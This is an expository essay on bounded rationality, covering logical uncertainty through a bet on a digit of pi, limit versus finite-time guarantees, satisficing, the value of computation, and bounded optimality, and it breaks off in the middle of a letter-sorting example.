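# Heuristic decisions under limited computation, and whether guarantees about the limit matter to limited reasoners

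## Limited reasoners, ideal procedures and what "in the limit" means

Bounded reasoning is the study of how people, computers and other reasoners decide when they cannot think for as long as they like. Every real reasoner has a computational budget, which is the time, memory or number of steps it can use before it must act. Philosophers, psychologists, economists and computer scientists have worked on the subject, many of them following the economist Herbert Simon, who pointed out that real people and firms have little time and limited powers of deliberation. Much of the mathematics of reasoning nevertheless concerns what a method does "in the limit", meaning after unbounded time, with unbounded data or on ever larger problems. Scholars disagree about whether such results matter to a reasoner with a finite budget, partly because they confuse several meanings of "in the limit".

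### A bet on a digit of pi

Suppose someone has ten seconds and a single laptop to decide whether to bet that the quadrillionth decimal digit of pi is a 7. The bet costs 15 cents and pays a dollar if it wins.

One way to decide is to compute pi to the quadrillionth place and look. This is an idealised procedure, a method of reasoning that someone has defined without regard to how much computation it takes, or has proved good only for a reasoner with unbounded resources. The laptop cannot carry it out. According to Yee's *y-cruncher*, the program of that name, which several teams have used to set records for digits of pi, computes a billion digits in ten seconds on a recent laptop chip and a hundred million in nine seconds on an older, smaller one. The quadrillionth digit is a million times further out than the billionth. The record of 314 trillion digits is less than a third of the way there,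 and according to Guinness World Records' *Pi-high computing achievement* (2026), it kept a single server busy for nearly 110 days and took up 2.1 petabytes of storage. There are formulas for computing a distant binary digit without the ones before it, but for decimal digits nobody knows a method that takes less computation than working through all the earlier ones. Even in binary, computing the quadrillionth digit took a volunteer project 1.2 million hours of processor time.

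In ten seconds, the bettor can reason that there are ten digits, that nothing she knows favours one over another, and that she should therefore give a 7 a probability of 10 per cent. The ticket is worth ten cents to her, so she refuses it at fifteen. She is using a heuristic, a decision rule that gives up any guarantee of the best answer so that it can be carried out in the time available. If the digit is in fact a 7, she has missed a profit of 85 cents. A heuristic can still include whatever reasoning there is time for. If the bet were on the last digit of a very large prime number, she could quickly work out that only 1, 3, 7 and 9 are possible, and a ticket on 7 would be worth 25 cents to her.

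The ten per cent rule has a good record but no proof. *Digits of pi* (2025) quotes Peter Trueb's finding that, in the first 22.4 trillion decimal digits, the frequencies of all sequences up to three digits long are consistent with pi being "normal". In a normal number, each digit has a limiting frequency of one tenth, each pair of digits one hundredth, and so on. Nobody has proved that pi is normal, and Razeto and Rossi's *Can π generate itself?* (2026) lists proving normality for particular constants among the outstanding problems of number theory. Even a proof would not settle the bet, because normality only fixes the frequencies in the limit, as the number of digits goes to infinity. It is compatible with any digit in the quadrillionth place, or with a run of a trillion 7s starting there.

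The bettor could in principle work out the digit at her desk, but she lacks the time. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) call this logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about a fact that thinking alone could settle. They distinguish it from empirical uncertainty with the example of a computer whose program we know but whose output we don't. If we are unsure of the output because we did not see the input, which perhaps came from a coin toss, our uncertainty is empirical and only looking will help. If we know the input and the program but have not had time to work out what the program does, our uncertainty is logical. Mathematicians face logical uncertainty about unproved conjectures. One example Garrabrant and colleagues give is the twin prime conjecture, that there are infinitely many pairs of primes two apart, which had considerable evidence but no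 proof when they wrote. Mathematicians can resolve such uncertainty without experiments, by reasoning further from axioms they already have. In November 2026, Brumfiel reported for NPR on a century-old mathematical hypothesis that AI had verified.

### Why probability theory is no help with the bet

Probability theory, the natural place to look for rules about uncertainty, doesn't allow for logical uncertainty. Garrabrant and colleagues give a short argument showing why, and they trace recognition of the problem back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950.

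Call a reasoner coherent if its probabilities obey the usual laws. Under one of those laws, if A implies B then Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B), since B holds in every case where A holds and perhaps in others besides. Now write φ for the claim that the quadrillionth digit of pi is a 7, and suppose that φ is true. Then arithmetic alone is enough to prove it, because anyone with enough time could write out the calculation. A statement that arithmetic alone proves also follows from any premise one cares to add, since an extra premise cannot spoil a proof. So φ follows from 1 + 1 = 2, and therefore

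Pr(1 + 1 = 2) ≤ Pr(φ).

A coherent reasoner is certain that 1 + 1 = 2, so if φ is true, it must be certain of φ too. If φ is false, the same argument applies to its negation and gives Pr(φ) = 0. The laws of probability therefore allow only two prices for the ticket, a dollar or nothing, and the bettor's ten cents is wrong either way. She has to compute the digit to find out which price is right. Bayes' theorem does not help her, because it is a rule for revising beliefs after an observation and she has nothing to observe.

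The assumption here is that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of what it believes, which philosophers call logical omniscience. It comes from the law about implication, which applies even to implications that nobody has noticed, rather than from a separate axiom of probability.

Leonard Savage, a founder of the theory of personal probability, raised the case of the remote digit of pi himself. To comply fully with the theory, a person would have to compute the digit even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for "the cost of thinking" without leading to paradox. The philosopher Ian Hacking took up the question and observed that the difficulty is entirely general.

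The standard defence of coherence is that an incoherent bettor will accept a set of bets that loses money however things turn out (a "Dutch book"). Suppose a bettor offers tickets on each of the ten digits at ten cents. Her prices add up to exactly a dollar, and a rival can find no fault with them unless he has computed the digit, in which case he can take her money every time. Her loss is certain only in the sense that the digit is certain, and nobody with the same limits on computation can use that certainty. Hacking and others have proposed suspending the law about implication until somebody has proved the implication in question, but something else must fix the probabilities in the meantime.

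### Limits, rates and bounds

Many of the theorems that people have offered as guidance concern what happens eventually, and "eventually" covers statements of very different strength.

A property is asymptotic if it holds only as some quantity grows without bound. Suppose one method needs 1,000n steps on a problem of size n and another needs n². The first is asymptotically faster, and it is faster on every problem larger than 1,000, but it is slower on smaller ones. On a problem of size 10, it takes 10,000 steps and the second takes 100.

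Convergence is the commonest asymptotic property. A sequence converges to a target if it gets as close to the target as one likes after some finite number of steps and then stays that close. In symbols, xₙ converges to L if for every margin ε > 0 there is a number N such that |xₙ − L| < ε for all n ≥ N. An old series for pi,

4 × (1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + …),

converges in this sense. After 100 terms the running total is within 0.01 of pi, and it never strays further off again. The definition requires only that N exist; nobody need know what it is. Nor does the start of the sequence matter. Put zeros in place of the first billion totals and the limit is the same.

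A rate describes how quickly the error shrinks. For this series the error after n terms is about 1/n, so each further decimal place takes ten times as many terms. Random sampling is slower. Razeto and Rossi estimated pi by scattering points over a square and measuring the share that fell inside a quarter circle, a method whose error shrinks as 1/√n. They used 22.4 trillion points, with coordinates taken from the digits of pi, and obtained 3.14159313, which is good to about seven digits. An eighth digit would take a hundred times as many points. A rate may also omit an important constant. Errors of 1/n and 1,000,000/n shrink at the same rate, but after ten steps the first is 0.1 and the second is 100,000.

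A finite-time bound includes the constant. It guarantees that the error or loss after a given number of steps is no larger than a stated amount. For the old series, the error after n terms is never more than the size of the next term, 4/(2n + 1). After 10 terms the bound is 0.19 and the true error is 0.10. The bound is too large by a factor of about two, but it holds at step 10 and one can calculate it without knowing pi.

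In 1706 John Machin's formula for pi appeared in print:

π = 16 arctan(1/5) − 4 arctan(1/239), where arctan x = x − x³/3 + x⁵/5 − …

The running totals of Machin's formula have the same limit as those of the old series, so a theorem that mentions only the limit is equally true of both. After 10 terms of each arctangent, Machin's formula gives pi correctly to fourteen decimal places, while 10 terms of the old series give 3.04. Coming within a billionth of pi takes a billion terms of the old series, but only six terms of each arctangent in Machin's formula.

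### Four quantities that can go to infinity

In the examples so far, the quantity that grows has been the number of terms in a series, the number of sample points or the size of a problem. Theorems about reasoning also differ in which quantity grows. The four that matter are data, thinking time, problem size and the power of the machine, and a result about one of them usually implies nothing about the others.

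When data grow, the reasoner sees more of the world. Statisticians' proofs that an estimate converges to the true value concern this kind of limit. So does the theory of universal prediction, which Ray Solomonoff began in the 1960s. It describes a predictor that does as well as any computable predictor, to within a constant amount of error. Garrabrant and colleagues note that the theory assumes logical omniscience and that its predictor is uncomputable. The predictor learns from a finite number of observations, but between observations it does more calculation than any machine could. Its guarantee therefore deals with limited evidence and doesn't address limits on computation.

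Thinking time can grow while the data stay fixed, as they do for the bettor with her digit. The theorems about logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and refining them over time, concern this kind of limit. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the method's good properties hold either in the limit or asymptotically "with poor convergence bounds", and they give an example of how little a limit can require. A reasoner whose beliefs become coherent in the limit may be certain both that a particular program outputs 0 on the input 7 and that it outputs 1, until the reasoner can run the program.

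In complexity theory, the worst-case complexity of a method describes how its longest running time over all inputs of a given size grows with that size. Each problem is finite and the method finishes every one, but the list of problems is endless. Yee's timings show a mild case of such growth, with the laptop chip taking 10 seconds to compute a billion digits of pi and 133 seconds to compute ten billion. A theorem about growth does not by itself determine the running time at any one size.

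Finally, the machine may become more powerful while the question and the time allowed stay the same. The older of the two laptop chips needs 142 seconds to compute a billion digits, so the newer one is about fourteen times as fast, and its owner can get the 500-millionth digit quickly. If speed goes to infinity, thinking takes no time, as textbook economics assumes of its reasoners. A more modest theorem, in Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, allows only a fixed speed-up. The paper defines a program as asymptotically bounded-optimal if, on hard enough problems, it does at least as well as every rival once it has a machine faster by some constant factor. In this definition, the difficulty of the problems goes to infinity.

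Arguments go wrong when people treat a result about one quantity as a result about another. Citing convergence as data accumulate does not defend ideal Bayesian reasoning against the complaint that a single update may take too long to compute. A worst-case running time that grows as 2ⁿ is also no reason to reject a method for problems of size 20, where 2ⁿ is about a million steps and a laptop finishes in well under a second.

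### Four standards, and the question

Russell and Subramanian also distinguish four senses in which a reasoner might be called rational. A perfectly rational agent acts at every instant to maximise its expected utility, given the information it has acquired. A calculatively rational agent eventually returns the choice that would have been rational when it began to deliberate. A metalevel-rational agent finds the best combination of computation and action, taking into account the resources the computation uses. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program that performs best in its environment, out of all the programs its machine can run.

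A perfectly rational agent offered the ticket on the quadrillionth digit immediately makes the right choice to buy or refuse. A calculatively rational agent also reaches the right choice, but perhaps a year after the bet has closed. Russell and Subramanian's example is a chess program that chooses the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. A metalevel-rational agent would spend its ten seconds in the best possible way, but working out the best way also takes time and is often harder than the original problem. Over a long run of such bets on digits from all over the expansion, the bounded-optimal program for the laptop would probably compute every digit it could reach in time and price the rest at ten cents.

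The question is whether a theorem about the limit can help a reasoner with a finite budget decide how to reason now or judge how well it is already doing. One answer is that limit results are of no use to such a reasoner, because nobody reaches the limit, any finite stretch of behaviour is compatible with it, and only performance within the budget counts, which is the idea behind bounded optimality. Others hold that a method that would still go wrong with unlimited time is defective now, and that good behaviour in the limit should be required of any method, as it is in the theory of logical induction. An intermediate position is that limit results matter only when they come with rates of convergence. The two routes to pi have the same limit, but a person with time for ten terms needs to know how quickly hers converges.

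## How a limited budget forces a reasoner to use heuristics

The bettor with ten seconds and a laptop had a method that was certain to find her digit, but she didn't have time to run it. Reasoners are often in her position because the work needed for an exact answer tends to grow much faster than the size of the problem.

### Tables and trees

A doctor wants a table giving the probability of every combination of some yes-or-no facts about her patients, such as whether they have a fever or a cough. Two facts can combine in four ways, and each further fact doubles the number of combinations, so the table for n facts has 2ⁿ entries. Ten facts need 1,024 entries and thirty need about a billion. At one byte per entry, the table for 51 facts would fill 2.25 petabytes, and a machine that read a billion entries a second would take 26 days to read it once. For 100 facts, it would take 40 trillion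 years.

She could instead use a heuristic and treat the facts as independent, which requires only one probability for each. For 100 facts, that means 100 numbers instead of about 10³⁰. But coughs and fevers go together, so some of her answers will be badly wrong. She knows exactly how much work the heuristic saves, but without the full table she can't say how many answers are badly wrong and has only a rough idea of how much accuracy she loses.

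Looking ahead in a game raises the same problem. If a player has b options at every turn, looking d turns ahead means considering bᵈ sequences of moves. Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) estimates that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal sequences, or roughly 32 options per move. A machine that examined a billion sequences a second would need about 30 million years to examine them all. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) cites Claude Shannon's estimate of 10¹²⁰ sequences for whole games of chess, which is more than the number of atoms in the universe.

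A machine a thousand times as fast can handle only ten more facts in the doctor's table, or look only one move further ahead for each player. Better methods help more. Alpha-beta search, a standard technique, skips sequences that cannot affect the choice of move. At best it halves the exponent, which reduces 10²⁴ sequences to 10¹² and the search time from 30 million years to 17 minutes. But looking twice as far ahead raises the time to 30 million years again. Complexity theorists study whether cleverer exact methods could always avoid such growth. Whatever the answer, a reasoner with a fixed budget and a large enough table or tree has to leave most of it unexamined, and needs some rule for choosing what to examine and when to stop.

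### Taking the first option that is good enough

In each of two chess test positions, Simon cut the number of move sequences he examined from about 10²⁴ to fewer than 100 by looking for a good move rather than the best one. A player who follows his procedure picks a move that seems to lead to a clearly won position, examines the opponent's replies, and tries another move only if one of those replies spoils the win. The saving depends on players being able to recognise many won positions without analysing them to the end.

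Simon turned this into a general rule, and a year later he named it "satisficing". The reasoner sets an aspiration level, the least it will accept, then looks at the options one at a time and takes the first that reaches that level. It doesn't have to rank the options or know anything about the ones it hasn't looked at.

Simon's main example is somebody selling a house who regards any price over $15,000 as satisfactory. Offers often arrive one at a time, and the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next. Simon gave this as his reply to the objection that the rule loses money by treating $16,000 and $25,000 alike. The seller's minimum price can also rise when satisfactory offers are easy to find and fall when they are scarce, so a seller who starts too high will probably still sell in the end.

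With enough information, a seller can calculate the lowest price she should accept each day. Simon showed that this equals the price she can expect if she waits and chooses well on later days, so she works backwards from the last day. Suppose she has four days and receives one offer a day, which is equally likely to be anything between $10,000 and $20,000. On the fourth day she must take what comes, $15,000 on average, so on the third day she should refuse anything less than $15,000. The same reasoning gives a minimum of $16,250 on the second day and about $16,950 on the first, and she can expect to sell for about $17,420. If she instead takes the first offer over $16,000, or whatever comes on the fourth day, she can expect about $17,350, which is less than $70 below the best she can do.

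The exact calculation works only because this seller knows how likely every offer is on every future day. Simon thought that real sellers would start with a high price, watch the offers and adjust, without knowing or calculating these probabilities. He also considered a reasoner who weighs the quality of an option against the cost of finding it, but rejected this as a general account because "the behaving organism does not in general know these costs".

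Artinger and colleagues surveyed more than sixty years of research and concluded that satisficing typically does worse than optimising when the reasoner knows all the options, outcomes and probabilities. When she doesn't, or when the problem is too large for anyone to solve, satisficing can do better than more complex strategies. It is also common in business. In a study of 628 used-car dealers, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2024) found that 97 per cent used some form of it. Most started with a price in the middle of the range for comparable cars and cut it by about 3 per cent if the car had not sold after 24 days.

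### The value of one more thought

Russell and Subramanian grant that satisficing describes many real people and firms, but they point out that it never became a general method for designing a reasoner. Simon's rule doesn't specify how good an option must be to be accepted, or therefore how long to search. Other researchers have tried to answer these questions by putting a value on thinking.

Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, describes a piece of Bayesian lore sometimes called Good's principle, after I. J. Good, by which a decision maker should never turn down free information, since at worst it leaves her where she was. By the same reasoning, someone who could think for nothing would never have a reason to stop. Because thinking does have a cost, a reasoner can compare the two:

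value of a computation = expected improvement in the decision − cost of the computation.

The cost of a computation includes the time it takes. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives the rule that a reasoner should keep thinking while some computation has a positive value, and otherwise act on the best option so far. A computation's value is the improvement expected from it minus its cost, and both must account for any further thinking it leads to. In *Resource Rationality*, Icard (2023) discusses the simplest case, which some philosophers call "Hamlet's problem", in which the reasoner can either act on a default or think first.

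The bettor gains nothing if she refuses the ticket on the digit of pi. If she computes the digit first, she has one chance in ten of making 85 cents, so the computation is worth 8.5 cents before costs. By the rule, she shouldn't run a server for months to earn that. If the ticket were on the 500-millionth digit, she should compute it, because the newer laptop would find it in a few seconds for a tiny fraction of a cent in electricity. If a ticket cost more than a dollar, the computation would be worth nothing, because no digit would make her buy.

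Good suggested in 1968 that a chess program could control its search in this way. He later used "type II rationality" to mean maximising expected utility after accounting for the utility lost by deliberating. Russell and Subramanian call this standard metalevel rationality.

*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) considers a reasoner that loses a fixed amount of utility, c, with each step of computation. It shows that the best policy takes, on average, no more steps than the value of perfect information divided by c. If each step of the bettor's calculation costs a tenth of a cent, she should expect to take at most 85 steps. In some problems, however, no fixed number of steps is certain to be enough. Suppose one option succeeds half the time and another succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, with equal probability. The reasoner can simulate the second option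 any number of times. Each failure cancels the evidence from a success, so if the two alternate, the reasoner keeps returning to its initial uncertainty. If c is small enough, another simulation is worth running each time this happens. The best policy still stops eventually with probability one.

### The regress

Estimating the value of a computation also takes computation. Before a reasoner works out whether to search another branch of the tree, it should in principle work out whether that question is worth its time, then whether this second question is, and so on without end. If it tries to answer all of these questions first, it never searches the branch.

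In one of the simplest cases Hay and colleagues study, a reasoner compares an option of known value with a single uncertain option that it can simulate. Computing the best rule for when to stop simulating takes time proportional to 1/c², where c is the penalty for each simulation. If the penalty falls to a tenth of its original size, computing the rule may take a hundred times as long. The model penalizes the reasoner for running simulations but not for this planning.

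A reasoner also cannot give each option a fixed score for how much it deserves attention, because the value of examining one option depends on all the others. In another of their examples, option 1 is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, and option 2 is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75. Finding out the value of either subtracts 0.2 from the reasoner's final result. The reasoner already knows the value of a third option. If the third option is worth 0, the reasoner should examine option 1 first. Option 2 has the highest average value and would still be the best choice if it turned out to be worth only 0.25, so examining it alone would not change the decision. If the third option is worth 1, the reasoner should examine option 2 first, because it can now choose the third option if option 2 turns out to be worth 0.25.

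Icard argues that a reasoner cannot, in general, decide how much to deliberate by deliberating. Once it has started thinking about whether to think, it can no longer act at once. At some level, then, it has to apply a rule without first checking whether the rule is worth applying. Such a rule is a heuristic, so even a reasoner that optimises its own thinking depends on one. It may still stop at exactly the right moment if evolution, training or a programmer has given it a good rule, but it cannot confirm this by reasoning within its budget.

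Russell and Wefald proposed a low-computation rule of this sort in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989). Their program estimates the value of each search step as though it were the last. This stops the regress because the program never has to account for later steps.

The one-step rule can stop a search too early, because changing the reasoner's choice may take more than one step. Suppose a safe option succeeds 70 per cent of the time, and the success rate of a new option is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. One successful simulation raises the estimate for the new option from 1/2 to 2/3, which is still below 0.7. Since a single simulation cannot change the choice, the rule gives it no value and stops. Two successes in a row would raise the estimate to 3/4, and they happen one time in three, for an average gain of 0.05/3, or about 0.017. If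 each simulation reduces the payoff by 0.005, running one and then a second only if the first succeeds reduces it by 0.0075 on average. This is less than the gain, so the reasoner should have continued. Hay and colleagues prove that the rule never makes the opposite mistake of recommending another step when the best policy would stop.

Russell and Wefald knew that their assumption did not hold in general. Their Othello program still soundly beat an alpha-beta program while examining significantly fewer positions. Both programs used the same function to evaluate positions, so the advantage came from better choices about which positions to examine.

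A reasoner can also do much of the computation in advance. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2018) published a method that learns to estimate the value of a computation. The estimate lies between the value of one more step, which is usually too low, and the value of perfect information, which is too high. The method learns from practice how to weight the two. The researchers tested it on deciding when to stop, dividing effort between options, and planning, and it came close to the optimum in all three. In a simulated emergency, it was still worth using after they counted the time the method took to choose its computations. Training also takes computation, but a reasoner can train once and use the result for many decisions.

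### Procedures that can stop at any moment

A reasoner sometimes can't choose when to stop thinking. *Optimal Scheduling of Contract Algorithms for Anytime Problem-Solving* (López-Ortiz, Angelopoulos and Hamel, 2014) gives the example of a program that must buy, sell or hold a share the instant its price changes. For such cases, computer scientists design anytime algorithms, which give better answers the longer they run. Calculating pi by summing a series is one such algorithm, because the running total gives an estimate after every term.

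Many good methods must be given their deadline at the start and may produce nothing useful if interrupted earlier. Computer scientists call these contract algorithms. A simple way to make one interruptible is to run it with a deadline of 1 second, then again from scratch with 2, then 4, then 8, and so on, keeping the latest finished answer. The worst time for an interruption is just before a run finishes. If it comes just before the end of the 8-second run, about 15 seconds have passed, but the latest answer comes from the 4-second run. Someone who had known the deadline could have spent all 15 seconds on a single run, which is 3.75 times as long. For the next run the ratio is 31 to 8, or 3.875, and it never reaches 4.

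According to López-Ortiz and colleagues, Russell and Zilberstein showed in 1991 that this factor of four is the worst case for doubling, and Zilberstein, Charpillet and Chassaing proved in 2003 that no other schedule has a smaller worst case. Once the first run has finished, not knowing the deadline therefore slows a reasoner by at most a factor of four. For a chess program that searches every line, with 32 options a move, a fourfold slowdown would reduce the search depth by less than half a move.

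### How many samples are enough

The best amount of thinking depends on the time and effort it takes, as a small example shows. Suppose a reasoner must choose between two options, A and B, and everything she knows implies that A is right with probability 0.7. She can't read off this probability directly, and can only imagine ways things might turn out. She imagines k cases, or samples, and chooses the option that most of them favour. Each sample favours A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3.

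With no samples she guesses, and is right half the time. With one sample she chooses A with probability 0.7, and is then right with probability 0.7, or she chooses B with probability 0.3, and is then right with probability 0.3. Her accuracy is

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58.

With three samples, the majority favours A with probability 0.784, and her accuracy is 0.614. A second sample alone would not have improved her accuracy, because it can only agree with the first or produce a tie. As the number of samples grows, her accuracy tends to 0.70, the best anyone can do with her knowledge.

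Now suppose that acting takes one unit of time, that sampling takes extra time, and that another choice of the same kind is always waiting. The relevant measure is then the number of right choices per unit of time, which is her accuracy divided by the total time per choice.

| Samples | Accuracy | Right choices per unit of time, at 0.1 units a sample | Right choices per unit of time, at 0.01 units a sample |
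|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.580 | **0.527** | 0.574 |
| 3 | 0.614 | 0.472 | 0.596 |
| 5 | 0.635 | 0.423 | 0.605 |
| 7 | 0.650 | 0.382 | **0.607** |
| 9 | 0.660 | 0.348 | 0.606 |

Taking one sample is best when each sample takes between about 0.03 and 0.16 units. At 0.1 units, taking three samples is worse than guessing. At 0.01 units, seven samples are best, though anything from five to nine does almost as well. A reasoner who kept sampling forever to reach the full 0.70 would never make a choice.

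*One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman, Griffiths and Tenenbaum, 2014) analysed choices of this kind, and *Rational Use of Cognitive Resources* (Griffiths, Lieder and Goodman, 2015) summarises the result. As the penalty for each sample rises, the best policy changes from always choosing the option with the higher expected value, which would take infinitely many samples, to deciding on a single sample. Somebody who does this chooses A 70 per cent of the time. Psychologists call this habit probability matching, and they have often treated it as a mistake, since always choosing A would be right more often. It is a mistake if samples carry no penalty, but it is the best policy in the table when each sample carries a penalty of 0.1 units.

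### Do people think this way?

In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which they spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and then asked them what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 per cent when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 per cent when it stopped at 65. Psychologists call this anchoring. Icard notes that it also shifts the sentences judges give towards a number, even when the judges know it is random.

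Lieder (2018), in *Beyond bounded rationality*, explains anchoring as the result of a sensible procedure that people stop early. The model he developed with colleagues uses the Metropolis algorithm, a sampling method from statistics. A person starts at the anchor and considers a random change to it. She moves to the new number if it seems more plausible, and sometimes even if it seems less plausible, then considers another change. If she continued forever, the distribution of the numbers she visited would match her real beliefs about the answer, and the starting point would make no difference. After only a few steps, she is still close to the anchor. Each step makes her estimate more accurate on average but takes time, so the best number of steps leaves some bias toward the anchor.

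The medians from the wheel of fortune fit this picture if both groups were moving towards an estimate of about 34 per cent and stopped with 36 per cent of the distance still to go. But those two numbers were chosen to match two medians, so a fit was guaranteed. The other factors that change the bias are more informative. According to Icard, the model accounts for the effects of financial incentives, time pressure and mental load, and it also implies that more extreme anchors produce more bias and that people who know the subject show less. Lieder and his colleagues also ran two experiments that varied the penalties for taking time and for making errors separately. People adjusted less when the time penalty was high and more when the error penalty was high, whether they had come up with the anchor themselves or the experimenters had supplied it.

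In *Rational use of cognitive resources in human planning* (2022), Callaway, van Opheusden and colleagues asked people to plan a route through a branching map that hid the reward at each point. Participants paid a fee for each reward they clicked to reveal, so their clicks recorded what they considered and when they stopped. The researchers also worked out the best planning strategy under these conditions. Best-first search, a familiar heuristic that always explores the most promising route, is nearly optimal in some environments but not in others. People changed their strategies to suit the environment, and the optimal model described their behavior better than any single heuristic did. People also departed from the model in systematic ways, which the researchers suspect reflect further mental limits that it leaves out.

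### Whether the costs are made to fit

Readers of such work may suspect that the researcher chose the costs to make the behaviour look optimal. Icard considers this the most serious challenge to all such explanations, since any behaviour is optimal under some analysis. In the sampling example, a researcher who is free to pick the cost of a sample can justify quite different behaviour. Choosing A 70 per cent of the time is optimal if a sample costs 0.1 units, and choosing it 87 per cent of the time, as someone who draws seven samples does, is optimal if a sample costs 0.01.

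The usual method does little to ease this suspicion. Griffiths and colleagues describe resource-rational analysis, which explains a mind's methods as the best use of its limited computation, as a four-step procedure. The researcher defines the problem, proposes a set of mental operations and how much computation each requires, works out the best way to use them, and compares the result with what people do. If the two disagree, she revises the problem or the operations and tries again. Critics of an earlier version complained that it had no rule for when to give up.

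Defenders reply that the penalty a model assigns to computation need not be a free parameter. Griffiths and colleagues point out that it can be derived from what else a person could have done with the time, as Vul and colleagues did. In an experiment with paid clicks, the experimenter sets much of the penalty in advance. A model with a fixed penalty can also make risky predictions. In the sampling example, cutting the penalty per sample from 0.15 units to 0.04 should not change how often people choose A, but a further cut to 0.01 should raise the figure from 70 to 87 per cent. Icard adds that a theory that specifies mental limits as well as goals can be wrong in more ways. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, observe that rival approaches have no advantage here, because infinitely many mechanisms could produce any given behaviour and psychologists have proposed so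 many heuristics that it is often hard to predict which one a person will use.

The reply works better for some of the evidence than for the rest. Lieder and his colleagues fitted their anchoring model closely to earlier studies by adjusting its parameters, including the time penalty and people's prior beliefs, so the close fit is weak support. The experiments that manipulated the time penalty are stronger evidence. But one of Simon's satisficers who lowered her standards under time pressure would also adjust less, so these experiments are better evidence that people respond to the penalty than that they respond optimally. When Lieder compared human decisions with the best heuristics available to a mind with the same limits, he estimated that people were on average at most 88 per cent as resource-rational as they could be. People who practised with a computer tutor he built, which gave feedback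 on how they planned, improved significantly more than people who practised without feedback, and the improvement lasted and carried over to harder problems.

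## The view that only performance within the budget counts

Lieder estimated that people are at most 88 per cent as resource-rational as they could be. He compared them with the best that a mind with the same limits could do, not with how well they would reason given unlimited time. On one view, this is the only fair way to judge a limited reasoner, because a method's merit depends only on what it achieves before the reasoner has to act.

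Russell and Subramanian argued for this view in 1995 as a criticism of their own field. AI researchers mostly designed calculatively rational programs, which get the right answer eventually, and then looked for ways to speed them up. The chess program that takes 10⁵⁰ times too long meets this standard, but in a tournament it would lose every game on time. A program that played the first legal move it found would score at least as well. Russell and Subramanian also suspected, but could not prove, that calculatively rational designs were a poor starting point for good play at tournament speed.

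### Choosing a program for a machine

Their alternative, bounded optimality, starts from a particular machine, or architecture, M. At each tick of the clock, M takes in an observation, runs a few instructions of its program, updates its memory and produces an action, which may be to do nothing while it goes on thinking. L is the set of all programs that M can run. The environment, E, responds to the machine's actions and keeps changing while the machine thinks. A utility function scores the whole history that results, and V(l, M, E) is the score when M runs program l in E. If the designer doesn't know which environment the machine will face, V is the average over the possible ones, weighted by their probabilities. The bounded-optimal program is the one with the highest score:

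l* = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l in L.

The formula needs no separate penalty for computation time, because a slow program acts later and so produces a worse history. The utility function is the designer's, and the program need not contain it or calculate utilities. The score covers the whole history, even if it lasts for years, but a program gets no credit for an answer it would have produced only after the history ended.

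A perfectly rational agent responds to observations in the highest-scoring way possible, even if no program on machine M could do so in time. Russell and Subramanian call a way of responding feasible if some program on M produces each action at the moment it is due. Computability is a much weaker requirement, since the program only has to produce each action eventually. In their chess example, a best feasible way of responding always exists because a computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold only a finite number of different programs (2 to the power 2²⁶, a number with about 20 million digits). At least one of them must have the best expected results under tournament rules, though Russell and Subramanian did not identify which.

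They compare programs, rather than single acts or deliberations, because a designer controls only the program. If the designer of the bettor's laptop demanded the best act every time, the laptop would have to buy exactly the winning tickets, however distant the digit, which no program on it can do. Good's type II rationality has the same defect, since a chess program that always searched in the best possible way would have to choose the right places to search before searching them. The best program will play badly in some positions, because the methods that fail there win games elsewhere.

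The program must also make more than one decision. For a single ticket on the quadrillionth digit of pi, the best program just prints the right answer, "buy" or "refuse", which takes no time or reasoning. Calculation is worthwhile only for a program that has to decide on tickets for many different digits.

Comparing programs can change which behaviour is rational. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, although both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. If unbounded players know how many rounds they will play, they betray each other from the start. They have no reason to cooperate in the last round, so they have none in the round before, and so on back to the first. A theorem that Neyman stated in 1985, and Papadimitriou and Yannakakis later proved, shows that almost full cooperation can be stable between players with limited memory. In the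 simplest case, a player with fewer memory states than there are rounds cannot count to the last round, so it cannot plan to betray the other player then. The theorem also covers much larger memories, as long as the number of states grows less than exponentially with the number of rounds.

### Sorting letters against the clock

Russell and Subramanian worked out the bounded-optimal program for a simple machine that reads the zip codes on letters and has to drop each letter into a bin before the next one arrives. Each of the machine's rules has a quality, q, which is the chance that the rule reads the code correctly, and a running time, t. A program is a list of rules to run in order. When the next letter arrives, the machine acts on the best rule it has finished, or puts the current letter in a reject bin if it has finished none.

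If the arrival time of the next letter is known exactly, the best program is a single rule, the most accurate one that finishes in time. One rule is also enough if there is no deadline and each second of computing reduces the value of the decision by a fixed amount, c. The best rule is then the one with the highest q − ct, where q is its accuracy and t is its running time in seconds. In both cases, running a quick rule first would waste time. Running more than one rule can help only when the deadline is uncertain.

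A small example shows how. A quick rule takes 1 second and reads 40 per cent of codes correctly, and a careful rule takes 5 seconds and reads 80 per cent. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds, and a rejected letter scores nothing. The quick rule alone finishes nine times in ten, so it sorts 36 per cent of letters correctly. The careful rule alone finishes half the time and sorts 40 per cent. If the machine runs the quick rule and then the careful one, it gets a careful answer 40 per cent of the time and only a quick one 50 per cent of the time. It therefore sorts

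0.4 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.52,

or 52 per cent, correctly.

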